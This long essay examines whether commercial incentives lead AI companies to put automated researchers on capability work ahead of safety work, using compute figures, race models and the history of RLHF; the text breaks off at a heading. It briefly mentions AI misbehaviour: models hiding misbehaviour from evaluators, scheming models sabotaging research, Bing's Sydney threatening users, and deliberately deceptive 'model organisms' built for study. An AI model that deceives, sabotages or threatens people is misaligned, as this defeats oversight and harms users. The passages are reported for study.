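# Commercial incentives and the split of automated AI research between capabilities and safety

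## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Automated AI research is research on AI systems in which AI agents carry out most of the steps, while people set the direction or check the results. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both use many such agents to help build their next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how far this has gone, gives a hopeful reason for doing it: an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

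Commercial incentives are a reason to doubt that hope. Even if agents turn out to be just as good at safety research as at making models more powerful, companies would still have to choose how many agents to put on each. More powerful models bring in customers, so companies may put more agents on that work, and safety could fall behind.

### Compute and what it buys

Compute means the chips and running time that a company uses to train models, run experiments, operate agents and serve customers. Agents use compute for inference, which means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the company itself, and for the experiments they set up. Assigning more agents to a problem therefore takes more compute, which the company cannot use for anything else.

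Capability research, safety research and serving customers all draw on the same supply of compute. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report their compute under roughly those headings and let outside auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), of the same group, show what such a report might look like in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their example uses made-up figures, with 64% of a company's compute going to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to research that does not advance capabilities, and 4% to filters that screen for misuse.

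Capability research is work that makes AI models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of this work, in which the model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

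Safety research is work that makes models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic describes an alignment project, which agents ran almost unaided, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves. The project measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it, over 800 hours of combined running time and with about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules,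 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size production models.

Some research is both capabilities and safety work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like the ones they preferred. This makes a chatbot less likely to say something harmful and much better at doing what a paying customer asks.

Anyone who counts safety research has to decide how to classify such work. Anthropic counts compute that serves both aims equally as capability compute, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. This keeps its safety total low. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also count doubtful cases as capability work. They are considering a legal or voluntary limit on capability compute, which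 would give a company a strong reason to relabel capability work as safety work.

### Easier to automate, or better supplied

Capabilities might pull ahead because capability research is more automatable, meaning that agents can do it better than safety research with the same resources. Capability researchers can often tell quickly whether an idea worked, because the score went up or the code ran faster, but safety researchers often can't. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that models may try to hide misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

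The commercial argument is about how many agents, how much compute and how much of senior researchers' attention each kind of research gets. It would apply even if safety research had clear, objective tests. Chan and colleagues make a small version of this point in a footnote, where they write that automation could free researchers to spend more time overseeing AI systems, but that the researchers could spend that time advancing capabilities instead.

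People who worry about safety falling behind often don't say whether they expect this because safety research is harder to automate or because it gets less compute. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace, but doesn't name a cause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports safety experts' fear in similarly general terms. The right remedy depends on the cause. Better benchmarks would make safety research easier to automate, but would do very little for a safety team with no chips.

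In practice the two causes reinforce each other. Agents get good at tasks that have tests and training exercises, and companies build those for the work they most want done. Chan and colleagues note that existing tests of AI research ability mostly cover software engineering, and they call for more that cover safety tasks. A company that neglects safety work this year may have agents that are worse at it next year.

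Jan Wehner included both causes in a forecast of the order in which different areas of AI research will reach a tenfold speed-up thanks to AI. Wehner scored five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up. Feedback quality and the degree to which labour, rather than compute, limits the work each had a weight of 2.5. The extent to which the work relies on engineering rather than insight had a weight of 1.5, and task length had 1.0. Companies' incentive to automate the area had a weight of 0.5, the risk that scheming models (ones that only pretend to cooperate) sabotage the work had 0.4, and available data had 0.2. Wehner based one set of scores on skimming papers and AI-written reports on each field, and got a second set from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The final scores are an average of the two sets, with Wehner's weighted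 five-thirds as heavily as the models'.

| Research area | Kind | Company incentive | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capability | 8.75 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capability | 9.12 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capability | 9.00 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | Capability | 9.38 | 6.21 |
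| Dangerous capability tests | Safety | 5.38 | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Safety | 4.62 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms (methods for the main training) | Capability | 9.38 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | Safety | 4.00 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.88 | 4.04 |

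In Wehner's scores, capability areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Breaking down this 1.24-point gap by factor shows that the two with the most weight, feedback and compute, almost cancel out. Feedback strongly favours capability research, but safety research is less short of compute, so extra labour from agents achieves more there. Most of the remaining gap comes in roughly equal parts from engineering content, scheming risk and company incentive, with incentive contributing about 0.3 points. Without incentive, capability research would still lead by about one point.

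Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The results are sensitive to the weights, which Wehner is quite unsure of. The model also leaves out how easily a field can split its work among many agents and the effects of researchers moving between fields. The weighted sum is a further problem for the commercial argument because it treats incentive as one factor among others. A field with perfect feedback but no compute would get a respectable score, even though it would produce nothing.

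Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, comes closer to treating resources that way. The safety tax is the investment needed to keep a technology safe. For AI, Cotton-Barratt writes, the amount of useful safety work will depend on how much people invest in it and how well AI can automate it, and the same is true of capability work. The balance between the two changes as AI gets stronger. Before AI passes human level, progress in automating each field moves at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead of the others. With mildly or moderately superhuman AI, agents may master some fields well before others, and capability research is more likely than safety research to be mastered early because good metrics are easier to design for it. With AI far beyond human level, agents can probably automate all kinds of research. At that point the distribution of progress depends on how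 people allocate compute and how fast returns diminish in each field.

The commercial argument applies most directly to that last stage. But Cotton-Barratt gives the stage only half a sentence, without data, and expects the most dangerous period to come earlier, while agents are still better at some fields than others. For the argument to hold, the split of compute must matter in that earlier period too. It probably does, because a field that agents find hard will progress even more slowly if it also gets few agents.

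### The steps, and what would count against them

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents do much of the work of AI research.
2. What they produce depends on the compute they get and the direction people give them.
3. Companies decide where the compute and the direction go.
4. Expected revenue and rivalry with other companies favour capability research.
5. So capability research advances faster than safety research, even where agents are equally good at both.

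The argument is pressing because agents already do much more than chores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own research and development Claude performs. By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large portions under close direction, and it did not operate without people on any of it. These ratings deserve some caution because Claude was in effect grading its own work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models study them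 and rate the level of automation.

OpenAI instead measures the share of tasks that agents finish unaided. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September post, says this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that part of the rise since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. The same article reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. For its successor in November, some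 described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

The evaluator METR, which worked inside Anthropic between August and October, also found that agents were better at assisting with research than at leading it. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and credits AI with roughly 80% of the speed-up. It also found that agents cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, the findings fit the argument, which depends on agents doing much of the work while people at the company make most of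 the choices.

The link between compute and output is less certain. Anthropic calls large-scale research progress "mostly a function of tools and resources", and OpenAI lists compute among the limits on progress. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. That is a large share, but it also suggests that researchers want to keep the rest. The claim would fail for safety if safety teams with twice the compute made no more progress because they lacked ideas or could not check the results.

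Anthropic's agents used $18,000 on weak supervision. In October, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used more than that on agents in a single day, $23,000 at list prices. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models. If so, the problems people choose to give the agents may matter more than the number of chips.

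Few would dispute that companies control how automated research is split between capabilities and safety. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Compute also moves easily within the company. In August, new security restrictions cut the chips available for one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week, and similar experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Companies would lose this control if a law or binding contract fixed the shares, or if agents began to pick their own research questions.

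The argument depends most on step 4, which is hard to test because companies seldom explain how they divide their compute. A low safety share is weak evidence, since Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research compute, from one week in July 2026, could reflect safety research needing little compute as easily as commercial pressure. Cases where safety conflicts with revenue are better evidence, which is why OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute matters so much. Evidence against the claim would include companies moving compute to safety despite losing significant sales, or customers willing to pay enough for safety to reverse the incentive.

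The conclusion does not quite follow even if all four premises are true. Safety research could keep up despite having a small share of the compute if extra compute helped capability researchers very little, or if safety researchers could reuse most of what capability researchers discover. Safety research could also fall behind and still be sufficient, because the amount needed depends on how dangerous the models are, and nobody has shown that it must match capability work hour for hour.

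Chan and colleagues propose comparing agents' performance on safety tasks and capability tasks, surveying staff to compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and pre-training teams, and breaking down compute by activity. Together, these measurements could separate the two causes. If agents did equally well on both kinds of task but safety teams reported a smaller speed-up, a shortage of resources would be the most likely cause. When they wrote in March 2026, it was unclear whether safety teams' productivity gains differed from everyone else's.

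## Why would a company point its automated researchers at capabilities?

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In it, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the chips are interchangeable between uses. The economist Li Gan quotes the phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a paper on who should pay for safety compute. Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If no chips are idle, an extra hour of compute for safety agents has to come from a paying customer or from work on the next model.

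### What one more unit of compute returns

Serving customers brings in money soonest, because they get the benefit within seconds or hours and pay for their usage. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, an average of nearly seven dollars of sales for each dollar of serving cost. The next dollar might earn less, but it would probably still earn a lot because customers are waiting for capacity.

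Capability research pays later and less reliably. A training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, and Anthropic warns investors that any given run may fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A successful run makes all the compute that later serves customers more valuable, because the company can use it to sell a better model. Most of that gain goes to the company and its customers.

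Nobody can measure most of the benefits of safety research in sales. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were unclear, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Some of the benefit reaches the company through customers who will pay for a model they can trust. The rest goes to people who are spared an accident, perhaps years later, and who may never buy anything from Anthropic.

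It also matters where the extra safety compute comes from. Gan points out that if it is taken from customers, they lose some service now, but every new capability still arrives on schedule. If it is taken from capability research, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models. A company has an obvious reason to resist cutting research if it is worried about rivals, and to resist cutting service if it has a queue of customers.

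### Revenue from better models

Customers switch quickly to the newest AI models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its IPO filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same report cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. A company that stopped improving its models could use all its chips to serve customers and have a very good quarter, but by the following year free models would match the ones it was selling.

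Anthropic also told investors in the September draft that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that being at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Wang and Soni note that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself.

Automated research gives a company a second return on capabilities work, because each better model can help build its successor. Anthropic calls this plan "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the plan as the core of the company's business and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to carry the plan out. A more capable coding agent makes later agents faster for every team, including safety teams. An interpretability result may prevent a disaster, but it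 usually doesn't have this effect.

Even a manager who cares a great deal about safety has a reason to put it off. Better agents next year could do the safety work for less, which is an argument for spending this year's compute on building those agents. Anthropic makes a similar case to investors, which *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times describes as the paradox that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. But more dangerous models arrive during the delay. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the danger of every AI model that comes after it, so the earliest units of knowledge protect the most.

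Companies also say that growth pays for safety. Sarah Friar of OpenAI argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that better models increase demand, and that the resulting growth funds research, infrastructure and safety together. Growth does increase the amount of resources for safety, but it doesn't by itself change safety's share. If a company doubles its compute and keeps safety at 5% of the total, safety researchers get twice as many chips, but so do capability researchers.

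### A private cost and a shared benefit

Safety research has large positive externalities, meaning it benefits people other than the company that does it. When a company makes a catastrophe less likely, its rivals and the public are safer too, but they don't pay for the compute. If the company publishes its method, rivals can also use it.

A company would bear only a small share of the harm from a very large accident. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts last year's gross world product at $118 trillion, so an accident that cost half a year's output would do $59 trillion of damage. Anthropic was reportedly valued at about $1 trillion when it filed for its IPO. If it lost all of that value, it would still bear less than 2% of the damage. A company that considered only its own value when making decisions would ignore the rest.

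A company bears most of the damage from smaller accidents itself. If its agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the customer leaves and may sue. Some safety research pays for itself by preventing such accidents. But the externality is largest for the rare, enormous harms that alignment research is mainly meant to prevent.

Capability research also leaks to outsiders. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. But a company can sell a new capability for some months before competitors catch up, while it has no comparable way to charge everyone who benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe.

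A company might point its automated researchers at capabilities even if its executives care about avoiding disaster. They would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, and many of them say they worry about one. But a rival's model could cause it too, so a company that holds back removes only part of the risk while bearing the full loss from doing so.

### Being overtaken

A small example with invented numbers shows how rivalry makes the externality worse. Two equally matched companies, A and B, each have a block of compute that they can put into capability research or safety research. The one that ends up leading the market wins $100 billion and the other wins nothing. If they choose the same thing, each has a 50% chance of leading. If only one of them chooses capabilities, its chance rises to 70%. A catastrophe would destroy the prize for both, and its probability is 10%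 if both choose safety, 15% if one does and 20% if neither does. Their expected winnings, in billions of dollars, are then:

| | B chooses safety | B chooses capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses safety** | A 45, B 45 | A 25.5, B 59.5 |
| **A chooses capabilities** | A 59.5, B 25.5 | A 40, B 40 |

Company A expects more from choosing capabilities whatever B does. It expects $59.5 billion instead of $45 billion if B chooses safety, and $40 billion instead of $25.5 billion if B chooses capabilities. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose capabilities and expect $40 billion each, when they could have expected $45 billion each if both had chosen safety. Their choices also double the risk of catastrophe for everyone else, a loss the table doesn't include.

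The result depends heavily on the 70% chance of leading. If the extra capability research gave a company less than about a 53% chance, safety would be the better choice for both. So it matters how much of a lead a company can gain from its compute, and automated research probably increases that lead, because agents let the company turn chips into research without hiring anyone.

Economists and others have built more careful models of this race. In the best-known model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), each company has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to apply, knowing that safety will slow it down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the model's other main assumptions, which are that a disaster leaves every company with a payoff of zero and that companies feel some degree of "enmity", meaning that they mind if a competitor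 wins.

Suppose there are two companies in the version where companies can see each other's capability. Let safety run from 0 to 1 and equal the chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster. A company's speed is its capability minus its safety. Winning safely is worth 1 to a company, and a safe win by the other company is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

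With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the companies think losing is as bad as a disaster, which is an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 80%. The risk is highest when the race is close and enmity is high. This result depends on the assumption that any increase in safety slows a company down, so it would be weaker if safety research made an AI model easier to train or sell.

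Jensen and colleagues (2023) model racing developers who buy compute and divide it between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which raises the chance of beating the others. For evenly matched developers, a higher price for compute leads to more safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Making chips scarce could therefore make things worse if safety benefits more than performance from extra compute.

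Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of companies affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

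That would explain executives who warn about AI and spend billions building it. But the effect of adding competitors is unsettled. Polborn, one of the three economists, reached the opposite answer a year earlier with a different model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players push an unsafe activity toward an unknown threshold, and crossing it threatens them all. Having at least two players creates the danger, but the players become less reckless with each one added.

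### How much of the race is rivalry?

The externality and the fear of being overtaken usually occur together, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a second paper by Gan, separates them. In the paper, each company chooses what share of its total compute goes to capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of total compute, and customers get the rest.

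A company's payoff is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, times a discount for finishing late, times what it stands to gain. The gain is the value of a surviving business plus a commercial prize, which the company is more likely to win if it finishes early. Each month's lead over a rival multiplies the company's odds of beating that rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. With two companies, a year's lead gives a 71% chance of winning the prize and a month's lead gives 52%. In the example above, a 71% chance would be enough to start a race, but a 52% chance would not.

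Gan then asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. The answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The N in front of r comes from the externality. A company bears only one Nth of the danger it adds, so it wants N times as much reduction in return for waiting. The rest of the formula comes from the contest.

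With two companies, each will wait a month only if the delay cuts the accumulated danger by at least 5.0%. Discounting and the externality account for 0.5 percentage points of that threshold, and the contest between the companies accounts for the other 4.5. With three companies, the threshold rises to 8.3%. If all the companies had to follow one rule chosen to maximise their joint profit, it would be 0.25%.

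| | Capability research, share of each company's total compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Removing the contest but keeping the externality lowers the three-company risk from 75% to 12%, about 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk only to 33%, so removing the contest afterwards closes about 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap. Either force alone produces much less risk than the two together. They amplify each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates needs much less incentive to hurry.

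The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would put 50% of their compute into capability research. The speed of the race was therefore an input, and none of these figures is a forecast. Adding companies doesn't always make each one race harder. If each new company adds its own fixed amount of danger, instead of accounting for part of the same total, the share of compute each puts into capability research can fall as the number of companies grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

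A more serious limit for studying the split between capabilities and safety is that Gan holds the safety share fixed and leaves revenue from customers during takeoff out of the payoff. A company in this model that could choose its own safety share would take compute from its customers and give it to safety. The model explains only why companies rush, but it does suggest that rushing would reduce gains in safety. When Gan raises the safety share of every company's compute to 25%, the three racing companies put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

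Other race models disagree about whether danger slows anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that hits all the racers equally cancels out of each one's decision, so they race just as hard however large it is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continuously adjust their speed while safety improves at a steady rate regardless of what they do. In one equilibrium, evenly matched companies both find it in their own interest to pause once capabilities get somewhat ahead of safety, but both race again if capabilities get too far ahead.

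### Investors and the bill for chips

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. Mint gives a slightly later figure of $901 billion, with about half due through 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year at that rate.

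About 80% of the $518 billion in spending described in the September draft could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Revenue, however, depends mostly on how much customers use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

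Large fixed contracts for chips could help or hurt safety research. Once a company has signed for the chips, they cost the same whether they run a safety experiment or a coding assistant. If demand fell short, the company might even have spare chips that safety teams could use without the company turning customers away. But its managers would want a better model most at that point, to win customers back. Fixed contracts make every missed sale hurt the company more, and the company commits to them years in advance, before anyone knows what the safety work will need.

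Anthropic isn't desperate for money. By Mowshowitz's account, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Ordinary shareholders couldn't order it to cut safety research, because the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors influence the company mainly through the share price and its need to raise more money later. Anthropic tells them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors without similar constraints. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

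### How the pressure reaches researchers

Reporting from inside AI companies describes how these incentives affect computing resources, staffing and safety testing. In May 2025 CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, who described a shift from research toward products. People familiar with the matter said that Meta's product group, GenAI, had been taking computing resources and staff from its fundamental research unit, FAIR. Meta said it remained strongly committed to FAIR. Industry experts also told CNBC that companies were taking more shortcuts in safety testing. That April, OpenAI had released a model even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "off". The company later said the decision was wrong.

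In a Financial Times report from early 2026, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. According to people close to the company, those who worked on anything other than language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks.

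Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true, since a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research and still turn down work that doesn't fit its main strategy.

The complaints about resources in this episode concerned capability research and products, so it doesn't show safety losing to capabilities. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data, which is capability research. People close to Tworek said the leadership had refused requests for more staff and compute, and others said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach. The teams behind Sora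 and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, also felt short of resources. Of those who left, Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research, worked closest to safety. Two people familiar with that departure said Vallone had an "impossible" mission, protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT, but they didn't attribute the problem to a lack of chips.

These incentives all favor work that will soon improve the flagship product. That puts both long-term alignment research and unorthodox capability research at a disadvantage, but safety work that fixes something ChatGPT's customers complain about may do quite well.

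## Which safety research does commerce pay for?

A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and code needs the agent to follow instructions, keep files confidential and report truthfully on what it has done. Research that makes agents reliable in these ways is safety research, and it also makes the product easier to sell. A company chasing revenue would therefore pay for safety research as well as capabilities research, so commercial incentives might create only a small gap between the two.

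*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three commercial reasons to do safety research: it can make models more useful, protect a company's reputation and help the company comply with regulation. Usefulness has the best track record, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, now central to commercial chatbots, came out of alignment research.

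### How an alignment method became a product

Engineers train a reinforcement-learning system by rewarding it with a score, and someone normally has to write the scoring rule in advance. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. If the rule only roughly matches what people want, the robot may earn a high score while doing something else. The researchers linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the six researchers.

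They replaced the written rule with a learned one. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learned to give the clips scores that would explain the person's choices. If it gave them total scores of A and B, it predicted that the person would prefer the first clip with probability

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

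Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The researchers adjusted the predictor to fit people's choices and trained the system to earn high predicted scores. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model, and described the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors also ranked answers that the models had written, and the team used these rankings to train a reward predictor. The team then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the predictor scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

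The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final stage of training took about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing in alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training a larger model.

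InstructGPT may be the clearest case of safety research paying for itself, although customers were mostly paying for a model that did what they told it to. It made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it had to stick to a supplied text, which is a gain in safety. But it was no less biased, and when testers asked for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3. It usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly address the problems that would arise only with superhuman systems, although several proposals for aligning such systems build on it.

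Human feedback is also a well-known example of spillover, the extent to which safety research advances capabilities. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in late 2022. Soon afterwards, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that it didn't yet matter much to revenue because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A commenter replied that human feedback explained most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, or 2% to 5% of the commenter's rough estimate of all AI investment in 2023.

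The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in early 2023 while calling itself Sydney. The commenter believed Microsoft had skipped this kind of training. If so, the alternative made a much worse product, but the commenter was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

The commenter holds that alignment research greatly sped up capability research by making chatbots profitable, while Christiano holds that both the speedup and the commercial reward were small. In both accounts, the more profitable alignment research is, the more it speeds up capability research, so the alignment research that companies most want to fund may also speed up the race the most. That also makes it awkward to write rules about how much safety research a company must do.

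Companies were slow to take an interest in training AI on human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical because the judgements were expensive, and people worried about alignment did much of the early work. Christiano thinks companies would eventually have developed the method anyway. But a manager in 2017 who assigned automated researchers by expected revenue would probably not have assigned any to the experiment that used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to backflip.

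### Accidents and lawsuits

Companies also save money by avoiding accidents. Threats made by Microsoft's Sydney chatbot damaged the company's reputation, and Delaney and colleagues think a more robust model, one that behaves well even on unusual inputs, would have prevented this. Robustness also opens up new markets, such as surgical robots and driverless cars, where customers won't buy a product that occasionally does something bizarre.

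Companies have less commercial incentive to research a harm when the feature that causes it is profitable. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) finds that companies' research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, and neglects the models' effects on users and society afterwards. One likely reason is that findings about those effects could hurt sales or invite regulation. The paper cites Character.ai, which faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. A less addictive chatbot would be safer but might earn less. Lawsuits give a company a financial reason to make its chatbot less addictive only if the expected damages exceed the lost revenue.

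Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to fix safety problems they know about, but it can also discourage research that looks for new ones. For example, some safety researchers deliberately build deceptive or otherwise misaligned models, called model organisms, to find out how such behaviour arises and whether safety training removes it. Delaney and colleagues warn that if a company has shown in its own research how its products could be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong.

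### Permission to release

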